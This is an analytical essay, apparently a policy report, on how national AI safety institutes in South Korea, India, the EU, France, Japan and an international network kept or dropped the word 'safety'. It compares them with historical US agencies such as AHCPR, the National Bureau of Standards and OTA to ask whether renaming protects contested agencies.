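South Korea committed to creating an AI safety institute at the summit it hosted with Britain in May 2024. That year, 유, 노 and colleagues, researchers at Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, described three worries behind the idea: that models make mistakes nobody can trace, that people misuse them for deepfakes and cyberattacks, and that a future superintelligence might escape human control. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, the government set up the institute to deal with these three kinds of risk. At the opening, the director, Kim Myung-joo, also promised to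 help Korean companies reduce risks that held back their competitiveness. This gave the institute a commercial purpose six months before Howard Lutnick gave the American institute a similar one and removed "safety" from its name.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), gives the date of enactment as 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's order. The act gave a legal basis to an institute that had opened eight weeks before enactment. Article 12 lets the science minister run an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain public trust. This definition of safety doesn't mention national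 security or discrimination, but it is broad enough to cover both.

The act also uses "safety" for a duty on companies. Under Article 32, developers of very large models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling accidents. When the act took effect in January 2026, Korean officials called this the first such law in the world, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The claim is doubtful, since the EU's duties for comparable models had applied since August 2025.

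Lawmakers have amended the act without changing the institute's name. Article 7 originally provided for a National Artificial Intelligence Committee, according to the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI). In the January 2026 version, translated in KLRI (2026), the committee had become the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, but Article 12 was still headed "AI Safety Institute". A Korean minister would need an amendment to the law to rename the institute, whereas Peter Kyle and Lutnick renamed theirs by announcement. However, the law permits the minister to run the institute but doesn't require it.

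The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists a broad range of duties, including research on ethics, advice to companies on foreign regulations, and assessments of how AI affects jobs and the environment. The institute also collects information on AI risks "from a national security perspective" and looks for weaknesses in national infrastructure. Unlike Britain's institute since 2025, Korea's covers both national security and ethics.

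Kim still used "safety" this broadly two years after the opening. 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, interviewed him for ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, the day of the national university entrance exam. One of his examples was a candidate who cheats with AI glasses, which harms honest candidates who never used AI. He also worried about agents that delete files or spend money, and wanted a person to approve any action that would be hard to undo. The institute plans to open a website where the public can report harm, possibly in early 2027. On 12 November, it and the science ministry recruited 80 volunteers to look for errors and dangerous cases. The institute will check their findings and pass them on to companies.

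The institute has far too few people for this range of subjects. Only six of its staff test models themselves, according to figures from a lawmaker's office cited in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). They have five servers with the specialised chips that large models need, two of them rented. The lawmaker's office doubted that this was enough to examine the biggest models or versions without safeguards. Kim proposes letting specialist companies do some of the testing, because testing for dangerous chemistry and testing for teenage addiction require different experts.

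Kim's institute can't approve or stop a model's release, and developers don't usually invite it to test their models. He said it would need diplomacy and new rules, as well as better testers, to get access before release. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, had proposed a new rule, an amendment to Article 12 that would authorise the institute to test systems already in use and publish its findings. ITIF also argued that the computing power used to train a model, which decides whether the model falls under Article 32, is a poor guide to its risks.

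The law also did not make the institute independent. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government research centre that lent it eight people as its first staff. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* described this arrangement as a limitation in 2024, when the institute planned to grow to about 30 people. In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, still wanted to amend the act so that the institute could control its own budget and appointments.

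Korea has become more worried about security but has not renamed its institute. In July 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a security-focused AI model for government bodies (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). Two months later, his ministry brought officials and companies together to write a national "AI safety" master plan (Edaily, 2026, *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동*).

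### India added inclusion

*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) examined the case for an Indian institute in June 2024. The government then consulted companies, academics, civil society and international organisations about its design, according to a parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, announced the institute on 30 January 2025. The government's news service described the institute's approach as "techno-legal" and listed eight research projects (Press Information Bureau, 2025). They included machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, tools for auditing algorithms, and work on bias. Two weeks later, Kyle announced that Britain's institute would not work on bias.

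That May, IndiaAI, the government programme that hosts the institute, issued a call for partners that made the institute responsible for AI that is "safe, secure, inclusive, and trustworthy". The institute's mandate is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write frameworks for governing AI, train people, and prepare the country for the next generation of systems. Bias appears in the projects but not in the mandate. Inclusion also covers more than bias. A chatbot that treats every English speaker equally but barely works in Telugu passes a test for discrimination among its users, even though it excludes millions of people who might have used it.

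India's preference for local methods makes sense, because an American test for bias might compare the treatment of people of different races but leave out caste. But none of the four tasks includes examining frontier models before release, and most of the developers of those models are abroad. India could therefore find out that a model serves its citizens badly only after they had started using it.

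The institute has a "hub and spoke" structure, in which universities, companies and other partners each set up a small unit to do part of the work. IndiaAI assigns tasks to partners based on their expertise and what they offer to do. This means the institute can study both caste bias and cyberattacks without one team having to choose between them. But its real priorities depend on who applies, and IndiaAI had to extend the application deadline by a month.

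India has used "safe" alongside other adjectives ever since. Press Information Bureau (2025), on the national AI guidelines of November 2025, uses the phrase "safe, inclusive, and responsible". The institute kept its name, and in March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), said the institute was working on "safety, security, and trust" and that its tools were still under development. India's promise to work on societal harms is therefore clearer than Britain's, but UK AISI published more experiments on bias before it stopped doing them than the Indian institute is known to have run.

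### Europe relied on legal powers

The EU AI Office never had "safety" in its name, though it opened with a unit called AI Safety. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and helps enforce the AI Act of 2024. The act's stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Discrimination falls under fundamental rights, so European officials can respond to a biased model without having to argue that it is "unsafe".

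For the most capable general-purpose models, the act uses the term "systemic risk", which means a large effect on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, whereas a company that refuses to cooperate with UK AISI risks only its good relations with the British government. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself, require changes, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

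Even with this power, the Commission's priorities are narrower than the definition. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice, whose "Safety and Security" chapter requires every signatory with such a model to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is not one of the four. Except for manipulation, the list is close to the risks Kyle named in Munich, although the law behind the code is much broader. People who write tests for frontier models seem to arrive at similar priorities even when nobody has told them to leave out bias. One likely reason is that these risks increase with a model's abilities, while much simpler models can also discriminate.

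### Languages that don't separate safety from security

The English dispute is hard to translate into German, which uses *Sicherheit* for both "safety" and "security". A German safety institute could therefore become a security institute without changing its name. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has "safety, public security" in English and "die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit" in German, where only the adjective *öffentliche* ("public") distinguishes the second phrase from the first.

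French has two words for safety and security, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but French engineers use them differently depending on the industry. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents and *sécurité* includes protection from sabotage. Aviation reverses the two, so *sûreté* there covers protection from hijackers.

France founded its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The article translates *sécurité* as "security", but the word could also mean "safety". The institute coordinates existing bodies under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry. One of its tasks is to analyse risks to national security, which supports translating the word as "security". But it also evaluates models' performance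 and reliability, which an English engineer would call safety. France chose the name two weeks before Britain's announcement in Munich, but the French word alone doesn't show that France chose "security" over "safety" before Britain did.

Chinese *anquan* is just as broad. Article 4 of Taiwan's AI law, *人工智慧基本法* (Presidential Office, 2026), uses *anquan* both for the threats that developers must guard against and for the soundness of the system itself. It uses a separate word, *zi'an*, for information security. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a group of Chinese research institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and uses *anquan*. Readers can't tell from these names whether the group's work includes state security or is limited to it.

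The British change sounds larger in Korean than in English. 김's ZDNet Korea article on staffing uses *anjeon*, protection from harm in general, for Korea's institute and *anbo* for Britain's. *Anbo* normally means national security, and Koreans have another word, *boan*, for the security of computers. The English word "security" covers both, so it is unclear which Kyle meant, but a journalist writing in Korean has to choose one.

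Japan avoided confusion over the meaning of "safety" by borrowing the English word. The institute's Japanese name spells out "AI safety institute" phonetically, and its 2024 guide to evaluation uses the borrowed *sēfuti* for a state in which an AI system is safe, fair, secure and transparent and protects privacy. The ordinary Japanese word for safety covers only the first of these properties. Japan can therefore use *sēfuti* for the broad idea that Kamala Harris tried to attach to "safety" in 2023, and the ordinary word for discussing accidents.

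### The network loses the word

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. The United States chaired it at first. The other members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain; India was not a member. The members agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development.

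The joint tests that the network ran under its first name were mostly about how to measure models' behavior. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the reliability of Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B, measuring its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The next exercise compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. A third, in 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The members had to agree only on the questions and how to score the answers, so they could run all three exercises without agreeing on what "safety" meant.

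In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) said the new name reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and the need to keep pace with the technology. It also argued that public trust in AI would help countries adopt the technology and create jobs. The press release uses "safety" only in the old name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the omission in its headline.

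The stated reason is believable, since the earlier tests were largely about measurement. But the old name had also become inaccurate, because by December 2025 only five of the ten members (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) had a body with "safety" in its English name. It would have been awkward for the American centre to keep attending meetings of "AI safety institutes" six months after Lutnick had removed the word, and "measurement" suited it much better because that was NIST's traditional business.

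The members therefore probably wanted a name the Americans could accept, though nobody has said so publicly. The press release quotes only Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and Adam Beaumont of UK AISI. It gives no separate reasons from members such as Japan and Canada, whose own institutes kept "safety" in their names. If the members aimed to keep the United States in the group, they succeeded, because it was still listed as a member in 2026.

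The network's later publications concern testing in general. It met again in Seoul in 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described the network's first joint guidance, intended for independent evaluators. The guidance explains how to define the purpose of a test, choose benchmarks, keep records and make results comparable. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means trying different prompts and tools until a model performs as well as it can, so testers don't mistake a badly run test for a weak model.

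Individual members wrote about open problems. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole system, including the software around the model. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test would inform and which results would change it. The members still study the dangers that "safety" once covered, including weapons and cyberattacks.

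South Korea and Singapore have also jointly studied how to test agents. Kim wants other countries to accept Korean results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market. That requires agreement on methods more than on a name. He also said that a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean, so a foreign result may not be enough for Korean users even if both countries use the same method.

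### From Safety to Impact

The summits dropped "safety" from their name earlier. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit. Biden and Sunak were still in office, so Trump's return can't explain this change. The subject had also broadened. According to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), leaders from Korea, Britain and eight other nations signed a declaration at the Seoul summit on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI".

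France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. India's Press Information Bureau promoted the Indian summit as the first in the Global South, with the themes "People, Planet and Progress" and more than 100 countries taking part in seven working groups, including one on "Safe and Trusted AI".

The number of participants is a simpler explanation for the summits' new titles than a campaign against "safety". Only 28 nations signed the Bletchley agreement on frontier risks. Most of the countries India invited have no company that builds frontier models and no institute that could test one, but they want computing power, trained workers and services in their own languages. A summit about frontier safety would have given them little to do. The new titles may still have made it easier for Washington and London to drop the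 word "safety", since the international process had stopped using it in its name by February 2025.

### Did keeping the word do any harm?

Keeping the word "safety" doesn't seem to have hurt the bodies that did so. Japan's institute has 31 people and plans to grow to 60 by the end of 2026 and eventually to about 200, according to 김. The Japanese government also adapted its policy to Mythos. A draft revision of its AI plan warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and supported work against misinformation, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

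South Korea's science ministry plans to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, 36% more than in 2026. This covers testing, deepfakes and ethics as well as the institute. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) compares it with the 6.1 trillion won for models, computing and data, which is 224 times as much and more than double the previous year's amount. In 2024 the ratio was 36 to 1. Korean politicians evidently don't object to the word "safety", but funding computing is a much higher priority for them.

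The Japanese and South Korean cases can't prove that Britain or the United States would have done equally well with the old name. No large party in Japan or South Korea has made "AI safety" a synonym for censorship, so keeping the word did their governments little political harm. Both governments also risked less in their relations with Washington, because American developers had never given their institutes the early access that UK AISI relied on.

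## Did changing a contested name save earlier scientific agencies?

Older American agencies are a better test than Japan or South Korea of whether a new name helps an agency that has enemies. Of the six discussed below, three dropped a word that people disliked. Two got into trouble over scientific results and kept their names. Congress closed the sixth, though nobody had objected to its name.

These are well-known episodes rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often renaming works. Statistical research on agency survival is better suited to that question. But the episodes show what the opponents wanted, and whether the agencies' names changed before or after their funding and duties did.

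### Back surgeons and the word "Policy"

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work. It replaced a small centre that had struggled for money. One lobbyist compared selling this kind of research to selling a dead fish wrapped in newspaper, and congressional staff put "Policy" in the title to suggest that the agency would do more than research. Its funding rose from $53 million to about $160 million by 1995. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray et al., 2003) argues that the marketing that won the agency its budget also nearly destroyed it. Kamala Harris's broad definition of "AI safety" had a similar weakness. It brought in more allies at the launch but gave opponents more to attack later.

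The agency's best-known products were clinical practice guidelines, which advised doctors on common conditions. For each, a panel of 15 to 20 clinicians and other experts spent 18 to 42 months reviewing the evidence and writing recommendations, and agency officials took no part in the deliberations. By July 1995 the agency had published 16 guidelines and sent out more than 15 million copies, according to testimony from Congress's audit office (Jaggar 1995, *Practice Guidelines*). The December 1994 guideline on low back problems advised that most uncomplicated back pain did not require surgery. An agency-funded research team had also found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and found that complications were common.

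Doctors were free to ignore the guideline, but surgeons feared that Medicare, the public insurer for older people, would use it to stop paying for operations that the evidence did not support, and that private insurers would follow. Jaggar cited preliminary figures from five hospitals where prostate surgery fell by 75% after doctors and patients learned about another of the agency's guidelines. That evidence is anecdotal, but it helps explain why surgeons took voluntary advice so seriously.

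The North American Spine Society formed a committee that attacked the research methods and accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon from Virginia, founded a lobbying group and organised letters to Congress. According to the history by Gray and colleagues, quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, one of his patients worked for Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee that set the agency's budget. Bonilla helped lead the House effort to end the agency's funding. At a hearing, he told the agency's head that many surgeons thought the study was biased, and that a perception that strong "may as well be real".

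Republicans had their own reason to distrust the agency, which had supplied data and cost estimates for President Clinton's failed health reform. The House Budget Committee accused it of playing "an advocacy role". The word "Policy" in the agency's name fit this suspicion, but a new name would not have satisfied its opponents in 1995, who wanted to abolish it.

The House rejected an amendment to eliminate the agency's funding, then voted to give it $65 million. Members of both parties had already arranged to accept the Senate's higher figure, and the agency received $125 million for 1996, about a fifth less than the year before. A spokeswoman later told a trade magazine, "We were cut in half" (Managed Care's *Washington Watch*, 1999), which is closer to the House vote than to the final budget.

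In 1996 the agency stopped writing guidelines. They had cost about $6 million a year, or 3% of its budget, though Jaggar warned that this figure might leave out related spending. The decision was defensible, partly because doctors found the guidelines too long. The one on depression ran to 327 pages, while a large health plan had managed with 44. The agency also kept much of the expertise. It no longer told surgeons when not to operate, but it still paid 12 centres to review research so that others could write guidelines, and it ran a clearinghouse for other organisations' guidelines.

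The agency kept "Policy" in its name until December 1999, when a new law renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ said that removing the word corrected the "misperception" that it determined federal health policy. The law also repealed the agency's duty to support guidelines, which it had stopped writing three years earlier.

One health researcher whose fellowship depended on the agency in 1995 later wrote, in The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*, that "The key was to remove the word policy from the title." He remembered the new name as part of the deal that cut the budget, but the name changed four years after the cut. By then, other things had changed too. The budget had been growing slowly since 1996, and the agency had a new head, John Eisenberg, who told a newspaper in 1997 that it was "reinventing itself" (Government Executive's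 *Reinventing a Health Agency* (1997)). Eisenberg was a friend of Bill Frist, the Republican senator and heart surgeon who sponsored the new law. The health insurers' trade association had also told Congress that its members needed the agency's research.

Congress had voted AHCPR $205 million for the following year by 23 November 1999, two weeks before Clinton signed the new name into law, according to the agency's *Agency Reauthorization Passes with Wide Bipartisan Support* (1999). The name may have made it easier for Republicans to support an agency they had once tried to abolish. But they had already succeeded in ending the guidelines, and the agency had found new allies.

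The comparison with the American AI centre is weak in two ways. Congress changed AHCPR's name in the same law that authorised the agency until 2005, whereas Howard Lutnick renamed the AI institute in a press release, which gave it no legal protection. AI companies also had less to fear than the surgeons, since customers were unlikely to stop paying for a model because an institute had tested it. Many of the largest developers supported the American institute.

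### "Quality" did not protect the agency for good

A House subcommittee tried again in July 2012 to eliminate the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), even though hardly anyone objects to the word "quality". The agency supports an expert panel that had recommended against routine mammograms for women under 50. According to Lin (2013), a family physician at Georgetown University, AHRQ distanced itself from that advice and repeatedly delayed the release of another recommendation, against a common test for prostate cancer. Opponents of President Obama's health reform still attacked the agency. It survived, and the Senate did not take up the subcommittee's bill.

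AHRQ has fared much worse under the second Trump administration. It lost an estimated 75% of its staff to dismissals and retirements and cancelled more than 100 research grants worth over $250 million, Mole (2026) reported in *"Sabotage": Experts, Lawmakers Blast RFK Jr. For Destroying Healthcare Research*. Many of the grants it ended in July had already faced indefinite delays, according to Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026).

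In 2026, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) still had its name, legal basis and appropriation, but it could hardly do its main job. Congress had given it $345 million for the 2026 fiscal year. By late July it had spent less than $15 million of this on grants, and it had not issued a new grant in over a year (Allen, 2026, *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency Devoted to the Safety of American Healthcare*). In late October, AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026) still described growing doubts about its capacity to make grants.

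Mole quotes two health policy experts, Aaron Carroll and David Atkins, who observed that disparities in care had recently become a partisan issue. "Disparities" appears in the title of an annual report that Congress requires from AHRQ. An agency that removes a contested word from its name can still get into trouble later over a word that was never in its name. But the administration cut many other scientific agencies too, so the dispute over disparities may explain only part of why it cut AHRQ.

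### Landowners and the "Survey"

In 1993 the Interior Department moved its research biologists into a new body, the National Biological Survey. According to a US Geological Survey timeline, the department wanted early warning of habitats in trouble and wanted to separate research from regulation.

Defenders of property rights did not trust the separation. American law can restrict what people do with land where endangered species live, so a national count of plants and animals might cost a landowner money. The government barred the researchers from entering private land without permission, and they objected that they could not properly survey wildlife or monitor pollution without information from that land. Opponents in Congress also complained that other agencies already did most of this work, according to EBSCO's encyclopaedia article *National Biological Service*.

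The National Biological Survey had become the National Biological Service by 1994, according to a chronology from the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center, one of its laboratories. The Interior Department was presumably trying to reassure landowners, since "service" suggests help and "survey" suggests officials walking across someone's fields. The new name didn't change what the biologists did or what regulators could do with their findings. House Republicans listed the agency for abolition, and some legislators said they would not fund programmes, including this one, that Congress had never authorised.

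The agency's budget fell by $5.1 million, or about 3%, to $161.8 million in fiscal 1995, according to its annual report, *National Biological Service*. EBSCO describes the cut more dramatically, writing that Congress "slashed" the budget.

In October 1996 Congress merged the National Biological Service into the Geological Survey as the Biological Resources Division. Almost 1,600 people moved, as Fenn recalled in *The Day the Biologists Came to Stay*, and the Geological Survey's planned budget grew to cover their programmes (LTER (1996), the newsletter of a network of ecological research sites). The biologists' agency had already dropped "Survey" from its name, but the Geological Survey had used the word since 1879, which suggests that the word was not the main objection.

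The biologists kept their work because they had moved to a respected agency, the Geological Survey, and had long-standing supporters. Their programme included research units in 37 states that dated back about 60 years, and the units' supporters had already persuaded Congress to restore their funding once, in the 1980s. By 2025 the Survey's biological research cost almost $300 million a year. Prices had roughly doubled since 1995, so spending on it had fallen at most slightly in real terms. That year Trump's budget proposed eliminating the research, as Doyle (2025) reported in *Trump cuts would scrap USGS biological research arm*.

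The American AI centre has been part of an old and respected agency from the start, a position the biologists gained in 1996. But the AI institutes were new, while the biologists brought decades of work and local supporters with them. A worrying test result from the American or British institute also has no legal effect on a developer, whereas a rare bird on someone's land could lead to legal restrictions.

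### From "alternative" to "integrative"

The Office of Alternative Medicine opened in 1992 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, with a budget of $2 million. A 1998 law turned it into the National Center for Complementary and Alternative Medicine (SourceWatch's *National Center for Complementary and Alternative Medicine*). The centre funds research on practices such as meditation, massage and spinal manipulation. Sceptical scientists complained that a federal centre gave unproven treatments undeserved respectability.

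In 2014 the centre's director, Josephine Briggs, proposed dropping "alternative" from its name. She said the word meant using unproven practices in place of treatments known to be safe and effective, and that surveys showed few people did this (Live Science's *New Name Wanted*). "Integrative", the word that replaced it, means combining such practices with ordinary medicine. The centre asked for public comments over three weeks in May and June (NIH's *NCCAM invites public comments on proposed center name change*, 2014). It had also wanted to add "Research" to the title, but Congress left this out when it renamed the centre the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health that December (NCCIH (2015)).

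Of these cases, NCCAM's comes closest to a change of name alone. NIH told readers in a newsletter, "Nothing, in fact, changes about NCCAM other than the name". The budget stayed at about $124 million, and the centre's scientists continued to study pain. The change doesn't seem to have won over the critics. SourceWatch, a wiki, recommends a review entitled "Integrative medicine: A brand, not a specialty".

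The centre was in no danger of closing, so its case can't show whether a new name saves an agency. Tom Harkin, the senator who had championed it since 1992, chaired the subcommittee that wrote its budget. According to an NCCIH timeline, an NIH task force that the centre co-led published standards for research on chronic low back pain in April 2014. Back pain was the subject that had nearly ended AHCPR, but these standards advised scientists on how to run studies and did not discourage surgeons from performing a profitable operation.

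Peter Kyle made almost the same promise about Britain's institute in 2025. But his renaming came with new instructions on bias and crime, so it resembles the NIH case only in how ministers presented it.

### The Commerce Secretary and the battery additive

NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. In the early 1950s it tested AD-X2, an additive that its promoter, Jess Ritchie, said would make car batteries last longer. The bureau's scientists found it useless. By early 1952 several federal agencies and a congressional committee had asked for new tests, and 29 members of Congress had contacted the bureau, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). Allen Astin, the bureau's new head, agreed to one more test, which he supervised himself that May. It used a procedure that Ritchie said was sure to reveal the additive's merits. According to Time magazine,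 the bureau tested AD-X2 three times and found it worthless each time.

In March 1953 Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new Commerce Secretary, dismissed Astin, complaining that the bureau had not been "sufficiently objective". The historian Joseph Martin writes that Weeks saw the verdict as an attack on small business and wanted friendlier leadership. On 3 April employees arrived to find two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card mourning Astin and the bureau's traditions (History Today's *AD-X2*).

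Dozens of scientific organisations condemned the dismissal, and Weeks backed down. Astin was back in his post by autumn, according to Physics Today, and he stayed until 1969. At Weeks's request, the National Academy of Sciences had appointed eleven scientists to examine the tests. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that they called the bureau's work "excellent" and the additive "without merit".

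The bureau won without changing its name or withdrawing its finding. But it lost a large part of its work that autumn, when the government moved the bureau's weapons research to the Defense Department. A separate committee reviewing the bureau had recommended the move because it thought such work didn't belong in a civilian laboratory, so the loss had little to do with the battery dispute.

The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) does not appear to have been suppressed. The report, dated 16 April, is marked "administratively restricted" and has a stamp approving its public release in 2015, but the accompanying text appears to be a standard notice for reports that the bureau prepared for other agencies. The Academy's scientists had enough data to reach a verdict, and *Physics Today* printed the verdict within eight months.

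Schooley, in *Allen V. Astin*, an account on NIST's website, calls the affair a turning point for the bureau. It is an imperfect guide to 2026, although the American AI centre belongs to the same agency and department. Anyone could buy AD-X2 and put it in a battery, but outside scientists can't repeat tests on an unreleased model or on one without safeguards. Astin's defenders also knew which finding they were defending, whereas outsiders had not seen the centre's results when White House officials stopped its reports in June 2026. And neither Collin Burns nor Chris Fall, the directors the centre lost that year, is known to have left because of a test result.

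### Gun research at the CDC

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began funding research on gun injuries as a public health problem in the 1980s. In 1993, CDC-funded researchers reported that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress accused the agency of campaigning for gun control.

An early version of the fiscal 1997 spending bill would have cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, reportedly the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before. Congress restored the money in the final act but directed the same sum to another purpose (Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*). The act also included the Dickey Amendment, which barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control".

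The amendment did not forbid research. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre when it passed, told PolitiFact that its message was "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." He also called it a compromise, because it gave nervous members of Congress political cover to keep funding other work on injuries. The CDC continued to fund some gun studies, but that funding fell sharply after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999.

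Congress later applied the same restriction to NIH, which considered it less limiting than the CDC had. NIH kept supporting research on violence prevention, including firearm safety, though with unstable funding. So the restriction's wording alone can't explain why the CDC retreated. Congress had already punished the CDC, but not NIH, by redirecting its money.

In 2018 Congress stated explicitly that the amendment did not prohibit research, which removed an excuse for doing nothing. But researchers still needed grants, and new money came only with the agreement of December 2019 (PBS), which gave the CDC and NIH $12.5 million each for fiscal 2020. According to Good Morning America, Rosenberg called it the largest amount the federal government had ever put into firearms research.

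The CDC kept its name and its other work on injuries, but largely gave up research on gun violence for about two decades. Kyle's instruction to Britain's institute was similar in that dropping bias might protect its other work. But nobody is known to have threatened UK AISI's budget over bias, so it is less clear what the institute gained. The CDC also retreated from an established programme, whereas UK AISI had published only two experiments on bias. Congress renewed the Dickey Amendment in spending laws year after year, while a British minister could quickly withdraw Kyle's instruction.

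### An agency with a harmless name

A dull name did not save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress founded it in 1972 to advise congressional committees on the effects of new technology, and it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. In fiscal 1995 it had a budget of $21.3 million and a limit of 143 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It closed on 29 September 1995 (Houghton, 1995, in *In Memoriam*), after Congress voted $3.6 million to shut it down.

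OTA had protections that the British and American AI institutes lack. Congress had established it by law, and the two parties had equal numbers of seats on its board. Critics still faulted OTA for being slow. Some reports took 18 months or more, so committees sometimes made their decisions before the advice arrived. Some conservatives also accused it of bias, especially in a study that doubted President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alleged that part of OTA had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis.

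These accusations probably weakened OTA, but it survived for another 11 years after the missile study. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that proposed closing it, praised OTA's "invaluable service" but argued that other bodies could do the same work. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and OTA was among the easier things to cut. That year AIP, a physics organisation, quoted a description of OTA as "the sacrificial lamb of the legislative branch". The Harvard Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls the saving from closing OTA "largely symbolic".

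OTA also had few supporters outside Congress. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said John Gibbons, who had run it for 14 years, in an article reproduced in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. AcademyHealth, an association of health researchers, later warned that AHRQ was in a similar position, as Republicans in Congress looked for savings and the agency struggled to show them its value.

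In 1995 the same Republican majority tried to abolish AHCPR, which had a more controversial name, a more controversial finding and a budget more than seven times as large as OTA's. AHCPR survived. It had supporters in the Senate, and it could stop producing guidelines and still have plenty of other work. OTA did only one thing, so it had no similar concession to offer, and its inoffensive name was not enough to save it. The comparison is imperfect because OTA belonged to Congress, and members could close it to show that they were making sacrifices themselves.

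Others took up OTA's work slowly. Congress asked its audit office to try one technology assessment in 2002, and the office had completed 16 by the end of 2019. Congress had never repealed the law that founded OTA, and that year the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final spending act left the money out.

The AI institutes are harder to replace than OTA was in one respect. By law, OTA could not run laboratories, and it relied largely on information others had produced. UK AISI has its own test ranges and private access to models, so a university or audit office could not simply take over its work.

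### What did each concession buy?

The cases involve three easily confused concessions: changing a word, giving up a function, and losing the freedom to publish findings.

| Agency | What opponents disliked | Change of name | Money | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHCPR | Advice against back surgery, ties to Clinton's health plan | "Policy" replaced by "Quality" in 1999 | About $160m in 1995, $125m in 1996, $205m in 2000 | Guidelines ended in 1996; research continued |
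| National Biological Survey | Possible effects on private land | "Service" by 1994; merged in 1996 | About $167m in 1994, $162m in 1995 | Continued inside the Geological Survey |
| Alternative medicine centre | Association with unproven treatments | "Alternative" replaced by "Integrative" in 2014 | About $124m before and after | Unchanged |
| National Bureau of Standards | Finding that AD-X2 was useless | None at the time | Lost its weapons research budget for other reasons | Finding upheld; director reinstated |
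| CDC | Research on guns | None | $2.6m redirected for 1997; $12.5m for gun research in 2020 | Gun research mostly stopped for two decades |
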